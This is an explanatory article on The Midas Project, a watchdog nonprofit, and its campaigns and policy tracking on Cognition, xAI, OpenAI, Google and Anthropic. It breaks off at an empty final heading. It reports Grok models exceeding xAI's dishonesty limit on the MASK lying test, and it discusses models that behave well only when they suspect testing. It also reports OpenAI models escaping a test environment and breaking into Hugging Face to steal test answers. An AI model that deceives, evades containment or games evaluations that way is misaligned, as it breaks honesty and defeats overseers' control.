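# The Midas Project: a watchdog group and its campaigns on AI companies, 2024 to 2026

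## Founding and first pressure campaigns, 2024

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that monitors AI companies and publicly presses them to take more care over safety. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and became its executive director. The group started with pressure campaigns and later began tracking company policies and investigating the industry's political spending. Much of its work concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston, as founder of "an AI watchdog group", on a joint statement by staff of rival AI companies. In 2024 the group was nearly a one-man operation, and most of the record of that year comes from Johnston's own posts.

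The Midas Project is named after the legendary King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that his food did too. The group's website credits experts such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell with comparing the legend to AI, because a powerful system with a badly specified goal can ruin the people who asked for it. The group also lists "a pro-technology attitude" among its values and wants progress in AI to continue.

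Johnston came from animal advocacy. After a degree at Harvard, he worked at The Humane League, which campaigns against the mistreatment of farm animals, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. There he learned the corporate campaign, which uses organised public pressure to get one named company to adopt one specific change. He wanted AI companies to adopt safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy that states which severe risks a company tests its AI models for and what it will do if a model crosses a risk threshold. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September.

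### The argument for campaigning

Johnston explained his reasoning in a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The Midas Project launched its first major campaign with this post.

Johnston's reasoning started from a market failure. AI companies were in an arms race, so even the most cautious cut corners. Consumers broadly thought the risks were serious and wanted the industry to slow down, but nothing in their daily use of AI products connected with that belief, and they had no obvious way to act on it together as buyers. Johnston called regulation, the usual cure for a market failure, the most promising solution, but it was coming too slowly, and the field was so young that nobody knew which guardrails would be most useful. That left voluntary measures, which companies had little reason to adopt without outside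 pressure.

Johnston cited cage-free egg campaigns as proof that public pressure could change how companies behave. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals threatened to expose food companies that fell short of what their customers expected. Customers already disliked battery cages, so campaigners only had to connect that dislike with the eggs at the local fast-food chain. Johnston wrote that virtually every US food company eventually promised to go cage-free, though he added in a footnote that it was unclear how many would keep the promise. He wanted to use the same approach in AI, exposing the least responsible companies so that they would catch up with the industry standard and start a "race to the top" in which companies compete for public trust.

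The analogy is weakest at that last step, because a company can satisfy a demand for a safety framework by publishing something vague, while an egg either came from a caged hen or didn't. By February 2025, Johnston had come to a similar worry. Reviewing a batch of company frameworks, he wrote of the race to the top that "I don't sense much urgency or rigor here".

At the launch, he had a different worry, that public advocacy can work too well. He thought protests against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had gone well beyond what was good for society. He argued that AI was different because it was unprecedented and uniquely dangerous, though he accepted that people would have to judge later whether he was right.

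The post also placed the group between activists who dismissed company safety policies as "safety washing" and those who demanded a worldwide halt to AI development. Johnston valued much of this work and was a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. But he also saw room for "targeted incremental change".

### The Cognition campaign

The first target was Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is an AI coding agent that browses the web and writes and runs code with little human involvement. Johnston argued that such an agent carries obvious risks of misuse and accident, and that testing for them before release was the bare minimum. As far as he could tell, Cognition had published no safety policy, and it had not answered the group's emails. The campaign called on the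 company to release an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy" (a safety framework).

In the comments under the post, Johnston explained why the group had chosen Cognition when OpenAI and Google were building far more powerful models. He said Cognition made high-risk systems, lagged well behind on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Size seems to have mattered most. He expected campaigns against larger companies to need more resources, and he wanted to build a reputation and a base of supporters before targeting the largest ones. He wrote that animal groups had done the same, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's and its eggs. He also conceded that AI left less time to work up to larger targets.

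Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on social media, or visit an online "action hub" that gave them small tasks, such as emailing or calling particular stakeholders. By the end of the year, the hub had around 60 users.

On 4 September 2024, less than three months after the launch, Cognition published an acceptable use policy. Johnston considered this a response to the campaign, but not a strong enough one. The campaign's role is uncertain because Cognition gave no reason for publishing the policy, and software companies commonly issue such policies without being pressured.

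The document also differs from the safety framework Johnston asked for, which would commit Cognition to testing what Devin can do and acting on the results. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) consists of rules and advice for customers. The current version prohibits them from writing malware, running phishing schemes, launching denial-of-service attacks or getting around the company's security measures. Cognition may monitor usage and suspend offenders, and it encourages customers to have humans review the code. The policy contains no commitment to test Devin's capabilities and no risk thresholds.

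Cognition has changed little since, updating the policy in November 2025 to cover the rules of outside model providers and in January 2026 to cover its other products. The *Devin* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public record of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists safety policies as "Unknown" and both safety evaluations and outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) as "None." The entry names OpenAI's o1 among the models behind Devin, so it was probably written after the acceptable use policy came out, in which case the index's researchers either missed the policy or did not count it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, and Cognition is not among them. The list does include Magic, another AI coding startup, so a young company with a narrow product can publish one.

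Cognition's silence on this subject is normal among makers of AI agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. The index excludes agents that only write code, so it is better evidence about the wider field than about Cognition.

Johnston had chosen Cognition because he thought it was too small to ignore a campaign, but it ignored the campaign's main demand and grew much larger. In *More Devins in More Places*, a May 2026 funding announcement, Cognition reported raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion, thirteen times the 2024 figure, with revenue running at $492 million a year. Its customers included Goldman Sachs, the US Army and the US Navy. The announcement did not mention a safety framework.

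### Objections and replies

Readers of the launch post raised several objections, and Johnston answered most of them on the spot.

One commenter thought Johnston had picked the wrong sort of company. He understood Cognition to be a "wrapper", a company that builds its product on other firms' large models instead of training its own. He argued that much of the danger from AI systems secretly working against their developers would come from models doing AI research inside the big laboratories, and that wrapper companies would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston largely agreed that the big developers mattered more, but cited the need to start small. Two years on, the commenter's forecast looks wrong for Cognition, which is still independent and has not faded. It has also begun training its own models, and describes one of them, SWE-1.6, as the most used model in Windsurf, its code editor.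 The campaign's original demand therefore fits Cognition better than it did in 2024, though this change came too late to help the campaign.

Another commenter doubted that the method would carry over to AI companies at all, arguing that animal campaigns had influenced companies that sell to consumers but had little effect on those that sell to other businesses, as Cognition mostly does. The commenter thought AI companies would worry more about losing staff or facing regulation than about their public image, so campaigns should target employees, investors and policymakers. Johnston replied that the animal movement's greatest success had come in a business-to-business sector, the catering firms that serve hospitals and universities. These firms have few customers, and losing one can mean losing a contract worth millions. He also cited Chicken Watch, a site that records animal welfare pledges,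 which listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The commenter accepted the correction.

The concession may have been too quick. Johnston had also said that universities and hospitals care about their caterers' practices partly because their students and clients do. An investment bank buying a coding tool has no obvious equivalent of those students. The Midas Project does seem to have taken the commenter's advice on employees. In its later description of its methods, it lists them alongside customers and civil-society allies among the people it mobilises against a company.

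One reader also questioned the group's own openness. Its website named no team or funders, so a visitor could not rule out that a competitor of Cognition was behind it. Johnston answered that he had posted under his own name, that a nonprofit's annual filings are public, and that campaign groups such as Greenpeace do not usually list their staff. He wanted to protect contributors, since the work could make "some powerful enemies". The reader replied that Greenpeace is a large, old organisation with a reputation to draw on, and that anyone hostile could find the names in a minute anyway. The reader's argument seems stronger, at least for a group whose whole demand on others was that they disclose more.

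Later in the year, while fundraising, Johnston himself raised the most serious objection, which was that adversarial campaigns might polarise staff at AI companies and turn them against safety concerns altogether. He had no direct rebuttal, but argued that such campaigns had worked in other movements and that almost nobody was using them against catastrophic risks from AI.

### OpenAI and deepfakes

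Besides targeting Cognition in 2024, The Midas Project co-led a petition against OpenAI, according to Johnston, over what he called the slow abandonment of its original safety and nonprofit mission. He probably meant a Change.org petition of 21 May 2024, *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety*, which fits that description but does not name the group. The petition accused OpenAI of drifting from its nonprofit origins, driving out safety staff and failing to give those who stayed the computing power it had promised them. Its eight demands included giving outside auditors early access to models, giving safety teams a "veto power" over releases, and freeing former employees from agreements not to criticise the company. Several demands were open-ended, and OpenAI could not have met all eight with a single step, so the petition was less focused than a corporate campaign. The group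 targeted OpenAI again in 2025, with far more documentation.

The Midas Project was even more loosely involved in the deepfake campaign, which Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, led before the US presidential election of November 2024. In Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024), the coalition called on social media companies to detect and prohibit deceptive AI-made images, audio and video of candidates, to label political content made with AI, and to give researchers access to data on its spread. The coalition sent its letter, Accountable Tech's *No Deepfakes for Democracy Letter*, to the heads of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. Johnston says his group cosigned the campaign and collaborated on it. The Midas Project is not among the letter's forty signatories, so the claim that it took part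 relies on his statement alone.

### Money and the group's own verdict

In late 2024 Johnston appealed for funds on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. He wrote that The Midas Project had spent less than $25,000 since the summer. He was its only full-time employee, and volunteers did the rest of the work. The group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant, $31,000, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on the long-term future. That was about a fifth of Johnston's base request to the fund, and he did not know why it had not given more. He was now seeking the remaining $119,000 through Manifund.

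He had heard that some institutional funders found the work hard to support because it was so adversarial and brought legal and reputational risk. The group had received tax-exempt status, which most mainstream funders require, only that month. He wanted the money first for a co-founder or programme director, then for a full-time campaigner, and then for contractors to improve websites that were "all homemade". As little as $30,000 would pay for a second full-time employee. The group's output has since grown, but it still gives no budget or headcount in its website's FAQ. It says there only that it relies on donations and that most of its campaign participants are unpaid volunteers.

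Johnston named the "weak track record from our first campaign" and the risk of alienating company staff as probably the strongest arguments against funding him. He did not claim a strong record of success on the group's central goal, changing how AI companies test and govern their own models. When he ranked his own group first in a forum vote among charities, he wrote that its record was no stronger than that of many rivals and that most of its value was speculative.

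Johnston's explanation was that companies can ignore a campaign until the group behind it has enough supporters and a strong enough reputation to threaten theirs. The Cognition result is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with the method not working on AI companies, and one small campaign is too little evidence to decide between them. Johnston said he would rather close the group than run it at its 2024 size indefinitely, and that he would consider winding it down or moving to other strategies if clear signs of impact did not appear. The group was already running one alternative, a platform that monitored changes to AI companies' safety policies and could produce results without any company's cooperation.

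## Tracking companies' safety promises, 2024 to 2026

The Midas Project could track companies' policies without their help because the companies had made their promises in public. In May 2024, sixteen of them signed the most important set, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The group graded the signatories in February 2025, and it also runs Watchtower, a public log of policy changes and alleged violations. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a violation alleged in the log can now also be a violation of state law.

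### The Seoul commitments and their report card

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to state the thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" and the steps the company would take to stay below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to staff and fund the work and to be open about its progress. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

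Johnston published the Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the promises came due. It assesses each company on five components of the commitment and gives it a letter grade. The five components presumably follow the promises above, though neither the group's home page nor its press release lists them. In the press release, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed at least one component. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

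Six companies passed every component but got no better than a B-, so the grades must depend on a policy's quality as well as its existence. The group's main complaint about quality was that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Some frameworks also had escape clauses. Google said it might not adopt its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones, and Meta promised certain security measures only as far as was "commercially practicable". The group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

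Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, on how companies carried them out. The pass-or-fail findings are more reliable than the letter grades because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Anthropic, which ranked first in the tracker, also got the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers governance and technical research as well as frameworks. OpenAI led that index on risk assessment.

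Johnston planned to keep the tracker updated, but in March 2026, thirteen months after the deadline, The Midas Project's home page still introduced it with the words "The deadline has now arrived". METR had counted four more signatories by December 2025, and xAI had replaced its framework twice by March 2026.

### Watchtower and the xAI deadline

The group finds most Watchtower entries by comparing a new version of a policy with the old one, or a policy with the test results a company publishes with a new model. It then posts an analysis of any mismatch. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the group's newsletter, Gallagher reviews the main recent cases and concludes that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. A log of changes and violations can't show how often companies keep their word, so the cases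 are better evidence that self-policing sometimes fails than that it usually fails.

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft safety framework, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when xAI missed the deadline, and TechCrunch credited the group in Wiggers (2025), *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) gives the deadline as 10 May. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card (also called a model card), the report on safety testing that companies usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

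xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) finally appeared on 20 August, three months after the company's own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the publicity hurried it along. Unlike many frameworks, it included a number that outsiders could check. xAI would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

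MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact neutrally and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

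xAI reported the following rates in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025):

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
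| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

On these figures, xAI exceeded its own limit twice within a month of setting it. Gallagher reports only the first case, and mistakenly calls Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% lying rate an "honesty rate". xAI defines honesty as one minus the lying rate, so 49% honesty would mean a 51% lying rate, which would put the model over the limit instead of just under it.

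xAI's defence of Grok Code Fast 1 was that the model was for coding and that the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The framework has no exception for coding models, though, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that customers could use this one for general chat. Gallagher adds that a model acting on its own, as coding agents do, arguably poses a greater risk of escaping human control.

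xAI had written in its framework that it uses the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell its models not to deceive users. The Grok 4 Fast card contradicts itself on whether that model had such an instruction. Adding one lowered the dishonesty rate to 21% with reasoning, but the rate without reasoning fell only to 54%, which is still over the limit.

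The breach is clear, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. MASK can't detect the greater danger, a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as dishonest. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of questions and gave honest answers on only 14%.

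None of this broke a law in 2025. At the end of December, just before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced the document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with the new law. It issued another version in June 2026. The Midas Project continued to put pressure on xAI, signing a 2026 letter, reported by WIRED, arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw its new owner, SpaceX, before SpaceX's stock market listing.

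### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Within days The Midas Project alleged that the release had violated SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance with the framework.

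The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model rates "high" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One column lists the required safeguards, which include protections against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) whenever OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. That column contains no exception for models with limited autonomy.

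The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention autonomy. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that can evade monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the "high" rating. It applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, including 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that, with this rating, it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the document, it acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and so could not prevent harm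 well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, which explains why OpenAI considers its protections sufficient. It added that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports The Midas Project's argument that the rating had triggered the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If the wording was unclear, the group said, the company should have fixed it before the release. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little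 of companies, which can choose their own plans and change them as needed, so long as they don't break them or lie about them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The company relied on proxies because, as it admitted in the system card, it had no robust test of long-range autonomy.

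OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and that risk partly depends on autonomy. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it might use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. Under that wording, OpenAI would have to demonstrate low autonomy in a Safeguards Report, so low autonomy doesn't excuse it from producing one.

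The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. It solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

Outside commenters mostly sided with the group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had examined the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI had treated the model as "high" on cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but had not applied the same caution to autonomy. All three are critics of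 the industry's safety practices, and no court or regulator has ruled on the question.

Mowshowitz had reservations about the law too. He thinks it punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them, and that the fines are too small to delay a release by even a day. Gallagher puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, for a company valued at $730 billion.

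California's attorney general has not publicly acted on the allegation. In February the office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) returned to the dispute and reported no state action.

By then OpenAI had disclosed that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Johnston said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The incident weakens OpenAI's defence for the later models, because the safeguards would apply to them even under the company's own interpretation, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

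Johnston also thought a plain reading put the models in the "critical" category, for which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. He conceded that the definition left room for dispute, since one version requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the category. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

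### Google and Anthropic

The group's charge against Google concerns an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that Google released on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The group asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

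A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing fits this inference but doesn't prove it. Google's first answer looks weak either way, because a score that more than doubles is a material increase whichever model produced it. Its second answer, if true, may satisfy a commitment to run evaluations, which would leave the group with the narrower complaint that Google didn't publish the results. Mowshowitz made that complaint too, calling the release without any safety discussion "rather unacceptable".

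Gallagher treats Anthropic's case as the most important because Anthropic had the strongest commitments to lose. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher writes that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the vague document became the legal obligation while the detailed policy remained voluntary. The article includes no explanation from Anthropic for keeping the two documents separate.

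In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. Explaining the change, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. He had always regarded the policy as a first version and wanted people to judge revisions on their merits.

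Karnofsky's point about pressure is serious, because a rule that tempts a company to misjudge its own models can be worse than a weaker rule it applies honestly. It also supports the group's argument that companies shouldn't be the only judges. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* was less sympathetic to Anthropic and described the change as part of an industry-wide weakening of commitments as profit incentives grow. Neither the compliance document nor the new policy appears to break SB 53, which allows companies to rewrite their frameworks. Compared with OpenAI's position, Anthropic's shows that the law gives companies an awkward incentive to put less in their binding documents, since that makes it harder to accuse them of a breach.

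### Who should write the standards

Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the rules they are judged by. Most reform proposals centre on independent auditors, but an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its own compliance framework, because the framework requires so little. The article's model is American accounting, in which a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The article also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to reach them. No such institution exists for AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

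According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones and technologists should lead instead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, so the two disagree mainly about whether the technologists who write them may work for the companies that must obey them. xAI's honesty limit offers some support for both views. The company set a lax limit and then exceeded it, as Gallagher would expect, but a legislature that had written the same test into law in 2025 would have been stuck with a poor measure of danger.

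## The OpenAI Files, the open letter and the IRS complaint, 2025

In 2025 The Midas Project also took up the question of who controls OpenAI. The company wanted a new corporate structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object. The Midas Project published a dossier on OpenAI in June, complained to the IRS in July and co-organised an open letter in August. The attorneys general settled with OpenAI in October. The most detailed assessments of that settlement come from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, AI experts and former OpenAI employees. The coalition opposed the restructuring and its lead authors helped organise the open letter, so it is an ally of The Midas Project.

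### A charity that controls a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Not For Private Gain (2025) stressed in a letter to the attorneys general that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits humanity, not to build it. Developing AI needed more money than the laboratory had, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it, according to The Fletcher School.

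The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and had to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI also capped investors' profits at no more than 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could make up to $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, for instance by automating most human labour.

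In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the profit caps.

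OpenAI could not make these changes freely, because a charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce that purpose, so state attorneys general enforce it. OpenAI answered to two of them: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, the state that chartered the nonprofit, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Abandoning nonprofit status altogether could also have cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems*.

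### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit technology watchdog, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025 as an interactive website of more than 10,000 words. Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report, according to The Verge's article *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The website credits The Midas Project with gathering the documents, so the Tech Oversight Project may have mainly helped publish and promote them.

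The two groups wrote that they had received no money or help from Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, or from any OpenAI competitor. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the groups didn't name anyone who had funded them in the statement.

The Files cover four areas: the restructuring, Sam Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 200 sources in its press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

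One of the strongest items concerns the agreements OpenAI gave departing staff. It comes from a Vox reporter who wrote in May 2024 that she had seen one. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions. Altman acknowledged the provision on X, but said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been there and that he hadn't known about it.

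Another strong item relies on two of OpenAI's own announcements rather than on witnesses. In March 2019 OpenAI said it had designed the subsidiary to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it described a structure that would "balance" the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, so the second quotation was slightly out of date by June, but the business was still going to become a public benefit corporation.

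The testimony about leadership varies in quality. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on preventing misalignment, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His judgement is signed and first-hand, although he gave it as he resigned. The Files take critical remarks about Altman by two other departed leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, from The Atlantic, and complaints by senior employees from The Washington Post. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, went further in the press release, stating as fact that Altman had repeatedly lied to board members.

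Very little of this was new. Fortune (2025) noted that the media had already reported much of it, and the Files describe themselves as a collection of "publicly documented concerns". They come closest to original research in matching directors' outside business interests with the decision those directors were about to make. Because the reports had appeared over several years and in many places, collecting them could still help an official judge a pattern of conduct. The press release called on "lawmakers and regulators" to treat OpenAI more warily.

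OpenAI had set out its position a month earlier in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta about a petition from California nonprofits. The company wrote that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles, but acknowledged that nonprofit oversight had put off investors. The Files accuse OpenAI of changing its structure to please those investors. Both sides therefore agreed that investors wanted the change, but they disagreed about whether it would fund the mission or displace it.

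### The complaint to the IRS

The Midas Project's tax complaint, announced in July, reused the material on conflicts of interest. Under the IRS rule quoted by TechStory, a tax-exempt charity must not be "organized or operated for the benefit of private interests". A related rule forbids a charity to pass its earnings to insiders such as directors. A conflict of interest alone doesn't break either rule. The IRS would need evidence that private parties had gained improperly at the charity's expense.

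The fullest summary of the allegations is *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025), an article by the cryptocurrency news site The Shib Daily that draws on the group's posts on X. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, ran a startup worth $4.5 billion that reportedly resold OpenAI's models. Another director had stakes in data centres and other AI infrastructure valued in the billions. Altman had invested in companies that did business with OpenAI, including the fusion firm Helion and the payments company Stripe, and the group argued that he could gain hundreds of millions of dollars. He might also receive shares in the restructured company.

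The group also alleged that OpenAI was about to abandon safeguards it had promised the IRS in return for its tax exemption, including nonprofit control of the business. It said the nonprofit often gave grants in the form of credits for OpenAI's models, which created customers for the business.

The allegation about grants fits the law best, because it concerns what the charity did with its own resources. How serious it is depends on how much the nonprofit gave in credits and whether the recipients could have chosen a rival's models. Altman's investments would matter to the IRS mainly if OpenAI had overpaid one of those companies or given it special terms. OpenAI had not yet completed the restructuring that would remove the safeguards. In its May letter to Bonta, it had already denied breaking the tax-exemption rules.

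The group warned that the violations could endanger OpenAI's nonprofit status. If the complaint led the IRS to revoke that status, the result could work against campaigners who wanted to keep the charity in charge. The IRS can instead tax insiders who take excessive benefits, which would leave the charity intact.

Nobody outside the IRS and OpenAI is likely to know whether the IRS acted on the complaint. Federal law bars the agency from telling a complainant whether it has opened an investigation or what it found, although the agency publishes the names of organisations that lose their tax exemption.

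Ellen Aprill, a scholar at UCLA's law school, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in the restructuring, still qualifies as a public charity. That makes a complaint like the group's harder to win, because a public charity may do business with its insiders on fair terms, while a private foundation may do almost none.

The conflicts have since drawn attention in Congress. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was opening an investigation into whether companies use nonprofit money to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold stakes. The letter made no finding against him.

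### Seven questions for OpenAI

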